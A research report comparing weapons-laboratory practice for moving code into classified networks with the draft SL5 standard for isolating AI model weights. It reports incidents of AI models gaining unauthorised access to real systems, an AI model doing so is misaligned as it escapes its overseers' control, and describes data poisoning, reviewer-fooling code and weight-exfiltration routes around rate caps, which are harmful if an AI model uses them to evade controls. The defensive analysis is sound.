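Ares, a Livermore code that calculates the flow of materials, is a well-documented example. One of its public test problems is Rayleigh-Taylor mixing, in which a light fluid pushes on a heavy one and fingers of each grow into the other. Another Livermore code, ALE3D, simulates a shaped charge, an explosive that forms a jet of metal. Ardra, which calculates how particles travel through material, has a test problem in reactor safety. Black, Bertsch and colleagues (2019), in *Sierra Center of Excellence*, used these problems to measure how much the codes gained from running on Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor. Ares ran its problem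 13 times as fast on Sierra as on the same number of conventional computers.

The laboratory also used stand-in problems to decide whether El Capitan was ready for classified work. According to *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), at least three unclassified codes from the weapons simulation programme had to run on it first. One of them, Ares, ran a mixing problem with 97.5 billion cells on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes, the linked computers that make up the machine. It worked at four times the rate it had reached on 4,096 nodes of Sierra. Marbl simulated an experiment on fluids sliding past each other, and Miranda simulated a wind tunnel.

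A stand-in problem tests only the parts of the code that it uses. Black and colleagues see this as an advantage when a team is adapting a code to a new machine, and they recommend choosing one problem and converting only the parts it needs. One Livermore team converted every loop in its code first, then had to redo some of them after learning more from a specific problem. But a narrow test can also miss faults. If no stand-in problem ever heats a material beyond a certain temperature, a mistake in the code for higher temperatures will remain until somebody runs a weapon problem that reaches those temperatures.

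### Proxy programs

A proxy program, or mini-app, is a small program that imitates one demanding part of a large code. Livermore uses one called Quicksilver to try out ideas for Mercury, and another called Comb to study how Ares passes data between processors.

Comb deals with a problem that appeared when Livermore moved to GPUs. As in the asteroid simulation, each processor handles one region of space and passes values to its neighbours. A cube-shaped region inside a larger block touches 26 others, counting those that meet it only at an edge or a corner. Before sending the values, the GPU has to gather them from scattered places in its memory. Gathering took almost no time on older machines but became a bottleneck on Sierra, because it involved a great many small tasks and a GPU takes a moment to start each one. Comb is public code that anyone can run, and the team could use it to compare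 several ways to gather and send the values without running Ares.

Proxy programs were useful partly because Livermore could not freely share its full codes with the companies building Sierra. Some of the codes were classified and others were export-controlled. Black and colleagues found that teams with a public mini-app got help quickly, while teams without one struggled to get support early on.

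Sandia uses proxy programs to check new versions of Trilinos, its collection of mathematical libraries. The lab runs 36 performance tests every night, including proxies for its EMPIRE and SPARC codes and two members of its SIERRA family, according to the Trilinos talk *HPSF25 Tpetra Performance* (2025). The results help the teams behind the full codes decide whether they can safely update.

An improvement that works in a proxy may be impossible in the full code. For example, a programmer might speed up the proxy by treating some quantity as fixed when the full code has to let it change. Teams also have to update a proxy as the full code develops, or the proxy's results will gradually stop applying to it.

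### Paired machines

A program that works on one computer can fail on another with different processors or system software. The laboratories therefore keep unclassified machines that resemble the classified ones.

| Laboratory | Classified machine | Similar unclassified machine |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore | Sequoia (retired) | Vulcan |
| Livermore | El Capitan | Tuolumne and RZAdams |
| Los Alamos | Crossroads | Rocinante |
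| Sandia | El Capitan, which it shares | Eldorado |

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes Tuolumne and RZAdams as the unclassified counterparts of El Capitan. Tuolumne is in the Collaboration Zone, so outside partners can reach it, and RZAdams is in the Restricted Zone. In a bulletin on automated testing, Livermore describes Rocinante as a "Crossroads class system" on the restricted unclassified network at Los Alamos. Eldorado's place in the table is inferred from its AMD chips, which are from the same family as those in RZAdams and El Capitan.

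The practice dates back to at least 2013, when R&D World described Vulcan as a smaller version of Sequoia for unclassified collaborations. Scientists from Livermore and IBM used Vulcan to develop a simulation of the electrical signals in a human heart, and some of the programming techniques were also useful for Sequoia's national security work.

Pairing can start years before the classified machine exists. In 2021 Livermore announced RZNevada, an early-access system for researchers to test El Capitan's hardware and software, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to get 200 petaflops Tuolumne supercomputer*. John Gyllenhaal leads the Livermore team responsible for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. He expected any code that compiled on the early systems to compile on El Capitan as well.

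Tuolumne has the same design as El Capitan and differs mainly in size, with 1,152 nodes, about a tenth as many. Some faults appear only when a machine runs at full size, and Livermore looked for these while El Capitan was still unclassified. A team led by Georgia Tech used an open-source code to simulate the exhaust of 33 rocket engines on all 11,136 nodes. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* (2025), Scott Futral, who leads a software group there, said that the weapons programme benefited most from finding faults in the hardware and system software that a smaller run would not have revealed.

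That opportunity ended when El Capitan started its move to the classified network on 17 March 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan Systems LC User Meeting* (2025) warned users that one of the machine's file systems would start empty on the classified network. Anyone who still needed files from it there presumably had to save them elsewhere and import them.

### Keeping the two copies in step

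A team that works on both sides has at least two copies of its code, and they will come to differ unless someone keeps them in sync. Programmers usually manage changes with Git, a version-control program that records who changed each line and when. Teams can share a Git project on a GitLab server. *Intro to LC GitLab* (O'Neill, 2023) lists separate GitLab servers for Livermore's Collaboration Zone, Restricted Zone and Secure Computing Facility. A change made on an unclassified server reaches the classified one only if someone imports it.

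*GitLab Autodiode Project*, a 2020 poster from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a tool the lab built to import such changes automatically. The main copy of a program stays on the less classified network, and programmers change only that copy. They add a small file to the project naming the networks that should receive it. Whenever a programmer uploads a change, the tool packs up the whole project and sends it over a one-way link. Software on the other side unpacks it and replaces the earlier copy. People there can read and run the copy but cannot change it.

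Programmers on the classified side put any classified code in a second project, which uses and extends the main one. Suppose flow-2.1 multiplies its mixing rate by a correction factor. The main project could contain a routine that always supplies the number 1, which leaves the rate unchanged. The second project could replace that routine with one that supplies a factor from a nuclear test. Programmers on the unclassified side would not see the factor, but they would know that the program has a place for one. If that revealed something about how designers adjust their calculations, the routine could be classified even when it supplies only the number 1.

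The advantages Sandia lists include not having to reconcile two versions, because only one can change, and not having to treat ordinary code as classified merely because someone wrote it on a classified computer. In 2020, however, the tool did not yet reach all of Sandia's higher networks, some of which had no GitLab server. It also did not transfer very large files or the written discussions that programmers attach to their changes, so someone on the classified side could see that a line had changed but not why. Sandia does not name any weapons code that used the tool.

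Automatic copying creates a security risk because Autodiode sends every change that a programmer uploads, including mistaken or malicious ones. In Livermore's published procedure, a person decides to send each archive. Teams inside can reduce the risk by keeping an older version in use until they have tested the new one.

#### Libraries without the internet

Tools like Spack normally fetch packages from the internet, which a classified machine cannot reach. Someone has to bring in every package beforehand and store it in a local collection, called a mirror. A Spack "recipe" specifies where to find a package, which other packages it needs and how to build it, but on an isolated network it is useless without a local copy of the package.

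One federal collection of about 100 scientific packages draws on nearly 500 others, according to Farber. A single missing package can stop a program from building, and an outdated one can cause a fault that doesn't appear outside the classified network. The Exascale Computing Project (2023) described how the team behind that collection copied recipes to local servers at each computing centre and tested the packages on the centre's own machines. That procedure covers supercomputing centres in general, and the weapons laboratories say little in public about how they maintain mirrors on their classified networks.

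#### Tests on both sides

In continuous integration, a server automatically builds and tests a program after each change. The weapons laboratories do this across sites. A team at Los Alamos or Sandia can start a test on El Capitan from its own classified GitLab server. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists similar arrangements for the classified computer Crossroads and the unclassified computers RZAdams, Eldorado and Rocinante.

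These tests connect the laboratories to one another but do not connect the two sides of the boundary. If a program passes on RZAdams and fails on El Capitan, the failure report stays on the classified network. Once a code is on that network, the three laboratories can share it there without another import, using file transfer tools that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory provides.

In the 2022 Los Alamos poster *U on Up*, Rosenberger proposed going further by using the same commercial cloud services on both sides. Programmers could then learn the system on unclassified computers and reuse their code and skills on classified ones. This would remove some faults caused by differences between the two environments, but not those caused by the classified data.

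### Why a correction made inside cannot simply go back

Suppose flow-2.1 crashes on a weapon problem, and a cleared programmer fixes it by changing one line on the classified side. The one-way link cannot carry that line back to the main copy. At Sandia, any data moving from a classified to an unclassified system must pass through an "Authorized Transfer Point", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started with Classified*. Like any other unreviewed output, the line needs a derivative classifier's decision before it can be transferred.

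Even a one-line change is worth reviewing. If the old line stopped the program when a layer became more than 100 cells thick and the new one allows 250, the new limit may reveal something about the weapon. A new instruction for temperatures above a certain value suggests that the weapon problem reached that temperature. A programmer's comment explaining which case failed could reveal more than the correction itself. But a line that prevents division by zero would probably reveal nothing.

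The team can't keep the correction only on the classified side either. The next import would replace the corrected file with the old one, and the crash would come back. A programmer could merge the two versions by hand after every import, but colleagues on the unclassified side would keep building new features on the faulty code.

A better method is to use the classified copy for experiments. Once the cleared programmer understands the fault, he or she can write a general correction in the main copy on an unclassified computer and import it in the usual way. No file leaves the classified network, but the rules protect information as well as files, so typing a secret number from memory would be as much a leak as copying it. A programmer who isn't sure whether the correction reveals classified information has to ask a classifier before writing it down outside the classified network.

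### Faults that appear only inside

Good stand-in problems and paired machines reduce the number of faults that appear only on the classified side, but they cannot eliminate them. A real input deck may combine materials and conditions that no public test covers, and a full run on El Capitan is too large for Tuolumne.

Some faults are hard to reproduce even on the same machine. *Experiments in Sustainable Software Practices for Future Architectures* (Ferenbaugh, 2013) reports that programmers at Los Alamos began to get different results from identical runs as their computers did more work in parallel. One common cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the fours to 1,000 one at a time, it gets 1,004 each time and rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the fours together first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Processors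 working in parallel may finish in a different order on each run, so the order of addition can change. Ferenbaugh found that some older methods turned these small differences into large ones. The programmers had usually recreated a fault, run the program again in a debugger and traced the error, but this often failed when the fault did not come back.

A team facing a fault on the classified side has three main options.

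| Method | What has to cross | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff debug it there | Only the corrected code, going in | Few people may have both the clearance and the skill |
| The team rebuilds the fault as an unclassified test | Only the corrected code, going in | The fault may not appear in the test |
| A classifier releases an error log | The log coming out, then the corrected code going in | Each new question may need another log |

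Debugging on the classified side is the most direct method, because a cleared programmer can stop the program when it fails and examine every value. With RAJA, the programmer can also switch a loop from the GPU to an ordinary processor and run it one cell at a time. If the fault disappears, the mistake is probably in how the loop runs in parallel, not in the physics.

To reproduce the fault outside the classified system, the team has to work out which features of the weapon problem cause it. A cleared programmer might replace the real materials with water and steel, then the real shape with a plain sphere, checking after each change whether the program still crashes. If it still crashes for a sphere of water of arbitrary size, the programmer can set up that problem from scratch on an unclassified machine, where everyone on the team can work on it. The team can also run this test on every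 later version of the program. Doubling all the weapon's dimensions would not make a safe test, because the proportions could still be classified.

An error log is the best choice when the uncleared author of a routine is the only person likely to understand the failure. Ordinary logs are often long and full of file names, dimensions and material names. A team that expects to release logs can have the program write a second, very short log containing only the name of the failed routine, the line number and the kind of error. Two classifiers could read it in a minute or two, if a classification guide covers its contents.

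Sometimes the quickest way to deal with a compiler bug is to avoid it. Livermore has traditionally tried to offer at least two vendor-supported compilers on each type of machine, so a team that hits a bug in one can switch to the other without moving any files. According to Gyllenhaal, this has become somewhat less effective because most compilers now share the same open-source foundation, LLVM, and can share its bugs.

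### Help from vendors

The companies that build the supercomputers often know the most about a fault in a compiler or processor, but most of their engineers probably have no reason to hold a nuclear weapons clearance. Livermore works with them in two ways.

Richards says that the laboratories gave vendor staff with clearances access to classified codes and that some of them worked at laboratory sites. IBM and Nvidia provided staff for a joint group called the Sierra Center of Excellence, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD did the same for El Capitan. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes vendor employees working "side by side" with teams from all three laboratories.

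For other engineers, the laboratory relies on substitutes for its classified code. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says that its current centre for designing hardware and weapons software together will work with vendors largely through proxy programs. When a team finds a bug, it tries to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the same bug. If a compiler mistranslates one loop in a classified code, a programmer can write a ten-line program on an unclassified computer, using a loop of the same form and invented numbers. If that program fails too, the programmer can give it to the vendor without sharing the original code or its output. Black and colleagues found that mini-apps often made it easier to share reproducers.

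This works less well for complicated bugs. A bug may appear only when dozens of routines interact, and a reproducer that includes enough of them to trigger it may contain much of the code that the laboratory wanted to withhold. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says that compiler bugs on classified systems need careful management when vendors are involved, but does not describe the procedure.

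### How long a series of corrections takes

The time lost to the boundary depends mostly on how many times a log has to move from the classified side to the unclassified side. The illustration below assumes, based on Livermore's figures, that an import takes 15 minutes and that a released file arrives 1.5 hours after the classifiers approve it. The number of corrections is invented.

Suppose a fault takes five attempts to fix, and the programmers can't see the classified side. Each attempt requires moving one log out and one new version in, so the transfers take 5 × (1.5 + 0.25) = 8.75 hours. The team also has to wait for five reviews. If a cleared programmer reads the logs on the classified side and makes each correction outside, only the new versions have to be transferred, which takes 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 hours.

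| How the team works | Logs released | Imports | Time in transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleared programmers read released logs | 5 | 5 | 8.75 hours, plus five reviews |
| A cleared programmer reads logs inside and corrects the code outside | 0 | 5 | 1.25 hours |
| A cleared programmer tries corrections inside, then rewrites the final one outside | 0 | 1 | 0.25 hours |
| The team rebuilds the fault outside and corrects it there | 0 | 1 | 0.25 hours, plus the time to rebuild it |

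Releases account for 7.5 of the 8.75 hours. Making them twice as fast would save 3.75 hours, compared with less than 40 minutes for imports. Rebuilding the fault outside is better than releasing five logs if it takes less than about a day, and the advantage grows if the reviews are slow.

The calendar delay would be longer than the transfer time. If each review takes an hour and the team needs another hour to run the program and write a correction, one attempt takes 3.75 hours. Only two attempts fit into an eight-hour working day, so the fifth would come on the third day. If no classification guide covers a log's contents, the log could delay the work for weeks.

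The team can save time by fixing several errors at once. If one log showed five independent errors, the programmers could correct them all after a single review and 1.75 hours of transfers. But a program often stops at the first serious error, and the next one appears only after the programmers have fixed the first.

None of the three laboratories appears to have published measurements of how long such a cycle takes. Livermore's figures cover individual transfers but not the reviews. Black and colleagues mention a team that spent close to two years and reported more than 60 compiler problems before it could build its full code for Sierra's GPUs. They attribute the delay mainly to immature support for Fortran, an older programming language, so the delay doesn't show how much time crossing the boundary adds. Sandia listed an end to manual transfers among Autodiode's benefits, which suggests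 that its programmers found them a nuisance, but it did not report how many hours the tool saved.

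## Proposed designs for an isolated cluster that holds AI weights

The weapons laboratories already run divided networks, but a comparable arrangement for AI weights is still largely a proposal. A group called the SL5 Task Force set it out in a draft security standard in March 2026. "SL5" means Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that the research organisation RAND published two years earlier.

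### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies about how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. It presents a scale in which each level describes a system that can probably stop a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers |
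| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so staff may not connect an outside device even to debug a critical fault. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The specialists largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

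RAND's scale covers only theft, not the integrity of the model, so a system's level does not show whether imported training code is safe to run.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the group's standard. Its acknowledged contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

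Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main example of a defender is a company that has almost automated its own AI research. They argue that such a company's models would be worth more for doing research inside the company than for sales to customers. If so, the company would lose less by cutting the models off from the internet than it would today.

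Unlike RAND, the task force wants to protect the models' integrity and availability as well as their secrecy. It also wants to protect research software, training data and the models' outputs. The draft supplements a US government catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A rule that seems to be missing may therefore be in the catalogue or due in a later version.

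The standard has changed little since March. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists an update on 4 June 2026, but the document is still version 0.1. The rule on outbound data in the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration* is worded as it was in the March draft.

### Two boundaries

The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network may span several data centres and offices connected by encrypted links.

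The isolated cluster contains one or more weight enclaves. Each holds the weights of the most sensitive models and the machines that need direct access to those weights. These machines train the models, run them to answer questions (inference), and adjust them for particular tasks (fine-tuning). Researchers also study the models' internal workings there (interpretability). Each enclave has to fit within a single facility.

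Under the draft, AI researchers work on the SL5 network, inside the outer boundary but outside the enclaves. They write training code on computers that are already cut off from the internet, so the code crosses only the inner boundary. Public software libraries and data sets have to cross both boundaries. At the laboratories, by contrast, programmers write much of the code on unclassified computers that outside partners can reach.

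| Boundary | What may go in | What may come out |
|---|---|---|
| Between the outside world and the SL5 network | Data that has passed screening in a staging area | Nothing by network; the draft has no procedure for releasing files |
| Between the SL5 network and a weight enclave | Tested and signed code, and queries to the model | Outputs within the rate cap; larger transfers on encrypted physical media |

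Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but staff can send code and queries into an enclave and receive answers electronically. A stricter air gap, like the one between Livermore's tape drives, would allow no electronic transfer in either direction. An enclave's separation from the rest of the SL5 network depends on equipment that limits what passes between them.

The rules on who may enter the buildings are hard to reconcile with letting researchers work freely in the outer network. Everything connected to the SL5 network has to be in a "Red Zone", a shielded area with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and normally no windows. The draft ranks jobs in five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level, which the draft elsewhere assigns to custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at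 all times. Read literally, these rules mean that a researcher who only edits training code needs either a custodian's clearance or a custodian as an escort. The task force may intend looser rules for offices, but version 0.1 doesn't include them.

### Screening what comes in from outside

Data from outside goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there searches it for "adversarial content", material designed to make an AI system misbehave. For example, an attacker might poison training data so that a model learns a hidden behaviour, or write a prompt that makes a model ignore its restrictions (a jailbreak). An attacker can also write a program file that makes an AI model approve it during code review.

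Files that pass the screening may enter the SL5 network. Files that the software flags or can't process go into quarantine, and people review them before the company decides whether to admit them. If there is too much quarantined material to review in full, the company may review only a sample. One passage of the draft appears to call for human review of all external data, but the detailed rule requires it only for quarantined files.

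Most imports would probably enter without anyone reading them. Suppose a company brings in 10 million documents and the screening software flags one in 1,000. Reviewers would need about 333 hours to read the 10,000 flagged documents at two minutes each. Any poisoned document the software missed would be among the 9,990,000 that nobody reads.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the best available defences against data poisoning as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. They want companies to fund research on detection and to record which version of the detector screened each item, so that old data can be screened again when a better detector is available. By then, however, a model may already have learned from the poisoned documents.

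### Code for a weight enclave

Computers in a weight enclave run only programs on an approved list. Staff must test each program and then sign it cryptographically, using a secret key to compute a short code from the file's contents. The enclave's computers can use a matching public key to check that whoever holds the secret key approved exactly this file, whereas a checksum cannot show who approved a file.

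The AI chips check signatures too, even for small routines that perform one mathematical operation. This is meant to stop an intruder who controls the host computer from giving the chips unapproved instructions. But the intruder could still run approved routines in a harmful order. For example, one routine might copy numbers into temporary memory, and another might send the contents of that memory out as results. Each is harmless in normal use, but together they could send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that chips accept only approved sequences of operations, or that programmers merge many operations into one larger routine and check it as a whole. They list as an open question whether either method is feasible for ordinary AI work.

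The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclaves. Programmers often investigate a fault by typing one command, looking at the result and then deciding what to type next. In an enclave, each new command would have to be tested and signed first. The ban would particularly hinder interpretability research because, as RAND points out, popular interpretability tools give the user full access to the weights. A researcher could prepare for a session by trying a program on a smaller model outside the enclave, much as weapons programmers use a stand-in problem.

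A signature is only as reliable as the testing done before it. If the tests miss a tampered library like the one in the flow-2.1 example, staff will sign it along with the rest of the program. The draft calls for testing suited to attacks by states but gives few details. It refers to a later section, where the task force's own guidance is mostly about hardware, including counterfeit detection and physical inspection, though the government catalogue beneath it mentions code review and penetration testing. The draft does not specify who may sign code or whether a second person must agree.

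### A freer area for experiments

Testing and signing every program would slow research, so the draft allows unreviewed code to run elsewhere on the SL5 network. Such code must stay in a confined physical or virtual machine with limited privileges. The main users would be AI models that write and run their own experiments.

For example, a model in the enclave might propose 50 ways to speed up training. It sends the plans out as text, and a less capable model on the SL5 network writes the code and tries each idea on a small model. Unreviewed code never runs on a machine with direct access to the protected weights. If an idea works, staff can test and sign a version of it for use in the enclave.

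The confinement can fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and a configuration mistake in another organisation's test environment let the models reach the internet.

A similar mistake on an SL5 network might give a model access to the company's research code and to other people's experiments, though it would not connect the model to the internet. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a possible insider threat. They expect many defences against foreign states to work against such a model too, but have left measures specific to misaligned models for a later version.

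### The outbound rate cap

Limiting the speed of outgoing data protects the weights because they are so large. A connection that carries 1 megabit per second would take about 93 days to send one terabyte.

The draft requires hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder who takes over a computer can change a software setting. RAND gives a low-capacity cable as an example. The limit applies to everything that leaves the enclave, so the equipment does not have to detect stolen weights, and encrypting them or hiding them in a table of results would not get them out any faster.

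Thiergart and colleagues do not require anyone to read outputs before they leave an enclave, but they want companies to monitor the traffic for hidden data. At 1 megabit per second, a 1-megabyte error log would reach a programmer on the SL5 network in about 8 seconds, whereas at Livermore two classifiers would have to read it first.

#### How large the weights are in practice

The 93-day figure holds only if the thief needs every bit. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models can still perform well with 4 bits per weight, so a thief could take a 250-gigabyte copy with shortened weights. Many models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and some of those parts may be dangerous on their own. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size.

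RAND also suggests specific limits. At SL4, the total sent over all network connections in a year might be 5 per cent of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network in a month by any means, including disks and paper, and several people must approve each extraction. An SL5 system must also meet the SL4 limit. The table shows how long a thief would need to steal the weights if each limit were the only obstacle.

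| What the thief copies | At 1 megabit per second | At 50 GB a month | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, 1 TB | 93 days | 20 months | 20 years |
| A 4-bit copy, 250 GB | 23 days | 5 months | 5 years |
| A tenth of the weights, 100 GB | 9 days | 2 months | 2 years |
| A much smaller model, 10 GB | 22 hours | 6 days | 10 weeks |

By this calculation, 1 megabit per second is too fast to protect a 1-terabyte model unless the company can detect a theft within days. Thiergart and colleagues write that a cap can prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", but that is true only if the weights stop being worth stealing before a thief can finish copying them. They give no figure for the cap and list the right threshold as an open question.

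A company with several enclaves also has to add up their bandwidth. If three enclaves hold the same weights and each has its own 1-megabit connection, a thief with access to all three could take a third of the weights from each and finish in 31 days. The thief would still have to get the data out of the SL5 network, which is difficult but possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the routes an attacker might use.

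#### How much useful data can still leave

The cap is practical only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, as they usually are for text. At about six bytes per English word, 1 megabit per second carries about 21,000 words a second. The stricter limit of 50 gigabytes a year allows an average of about 260 words a second, which many researchers and their AI agents would have to share.

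The draft suggests ways to save capacity. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model produces 10,000 words of reasoning and a 300-word answer, sending only the answer cuts the traffic by 97 per cent, but anyone who wants to check the reasoning has to do so inside the enclave. Staff can also combine many results into a summary, or move a system into the enclave if it needs a lot of data.

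These savings are not enough if dangerous models become small. For a 10-gigabyte model, a yearly limit of five per cent of the model's size allows half a gigabyte of output, or fewer than three words a second for the whole company. RAND warns that small models may make rate limits unworkable, and Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls if the weights are not much larger than the necessary outputs.

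Secrets much smaller than the weights can pass through any practical cap on outgoing data. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) points out that a valuable improvement to an AI algorithm may be only a couple of lines of code. A thief could also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it, a method called distillation. A connection that takes 93 days to copy 1 terabyte of weights could carry about 170 billion words of answers in the same time.

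Some of the specialists RAND interviewed considered rate limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group when a company has very large models and needs mostly text from them, but it does not show how much output a company with thousands of AI agents would need.

### Training across several sites

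The cap may rule out training one model across two sites, which AI companies might otherwise want to do. In this kind of training, the computers at each site calculate how much to adjust every weight, and the sites then combine these adjustments, called gradients. A full set of gradients has one number for each weight, so it can be about as large as the weights. At 1 megabit per second, exchanging 1 terabyte of gradients once would take 93 days, and ordinary training requires many exchanges.

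Thiergart and colleagues also forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Staff may carry larger amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. In the draft's one speculative example, sites exchange gradients by disk once a day. Moving 1 terabyte a day is equivalent to a connection of about 93 megabits per second. That might suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, if each site can practise usefully for a full day without the other's results. But staff would also carry a package about as large as the weights out of the enclave every day, so the method's safety would depend on the encryption and on the people carrying the disks.

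Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states. They require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection between facilities, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

Some of their other unsolved problems concern equipment and people. The draft calls for the AI chip to control some protections itself, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor for them. A chip maker has to design such protections in years ahead. Private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can. A company's own security officer would certify its buildings, and the task force questions how much assurance that would give.

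### What AI companies do now

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies had roughly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have some SL4 measures. Her estimate was informal because the companies do not publish their levels. She also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold its weights. It gave the same reason as the task force, that the size of the weights helps the defender. Its February 2026 risk report lists these limits among ten notable controls but doesn't give a figure for them.

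| | Draft SL5 standard | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks | Separate internal networks for systems of different sensitivity |
| Outbound limit | Hardware cap on each weight enclave | Network-level limits on sensitive systems |
| Approved software only | On everything in a weight enclave | On employees' devices |
| Access to weights | Two people, including a custodian | A second employee approves requests |
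| Intended attackers | The most capable states | Most non-state attackers |

Anthropic's limits are meant to make theft slower and easier to detect. The company has not isolated its main models, because it sells access to them directly and through three large cloud services. A person reviews new code, and a Claude model checks it for security flaws, before it enters the company's shared repositories. Research code does not always go into those repositories, so some of it may miss this review. The draft would require that any code that runs in an enclave, including research code, be tested and signed.

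Anthropic states that its security programme does not cover attacks by capable states or "sophisticated insiders", and that defending against them would take more investment than it has made. It defines these insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The programme therefore excludes the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights, although the second approval should make it harder for one of them to act alone. Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025. Before then, the only insiders its policy excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

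According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends a higher standard for the industry and names RAND's SL4. Anthropic also supplies models through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance. As of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor how people used the models there.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, apparently more powerful than its best public one, that it did not plan to release. A company could keep such a model on an isolated network without cutting off any customers, but its researchers would have to work within the network's limits on code and outputs.

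## What the laboratories' practice implies for training code written outside

A company that moves a model to an isolated cluster will usually want to keep training it, and its programmers will want to write the code somewhere less restrictive. The weapons laboratories seem to have solved this problem already, since their programmers write physics code on unclassified computers and run it with secret data on classified ones. An AI developer could likewise write training code outside the isolated cluster and run it inside.

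The comparison rests on four assumptions: the secret is not in the code, programmers can test the code without the secret, imports need little checking, and people can read the few outputs they need. All four are roughly true of a program like flow-2.1 but less true of training code. How much less depends partly on what "outside" means. In the draft SL5 standard, programmers work outside the weight enclave but on a network that is also cut off from the internet. A company could instead let them use ordinary office computers, which would be closer to Livermore's Collaboration Zone.

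### Weights are separate from the code, but methods are not

Model weights are easier to keep out of source code than weapon data is. A training program reads the weights from one file and writes the updated ones to another. The code specifies how many weights there are and how they connect, but not their values. A weapons programmer might type a secret dimension into the source code as a default, but a model with billions of weights has too many for anyone to type in.

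But training code can itself contain secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how companies could protect the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years ahead of a rival's could match the rival with about an eighth of the computing.

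A thief with enough chips, data and skilled engineers can use a stolen method in every model he or she trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that can be run at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some methods more valuable, in some respects, than any single model. The closest equivalent to such a method at the weapons laboratories is a complete design code.

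Some of these methods take very little code. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes how the company dealt with instability while training very large models. One precaution was to keep one quantity inside the network between −10 and 10. This takes about one line of code, and a rival who read it could copy the precaution without repeating the work behind it. The limit resembles a normalisation factor in Code K.

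The laboratories' remedy for such numbers works here too. The training program can read its limits and other tuned settings from a file that stays in the enclave, as a simulation reads its input deck, and the copy outside can use harmless values. This doesn't help when the method to be protected is in the program's logic. For example, DeepSeek's models have a routing network that decides which specialised parts of the model, called experts, process each piece of text. The company found that training was more stable if the program computed these choices ahead of time and stored them. Programmers could not write or test the code for this without knowing the method.

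A company may also decide that its methods need less protection than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 of RAND's scale and its methods at level 2 of a parallel scale. Some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks, and others, including DeepSeek's fixes, are already public. A company that publishes its methods loses little by writing its training code on ordinary computers.

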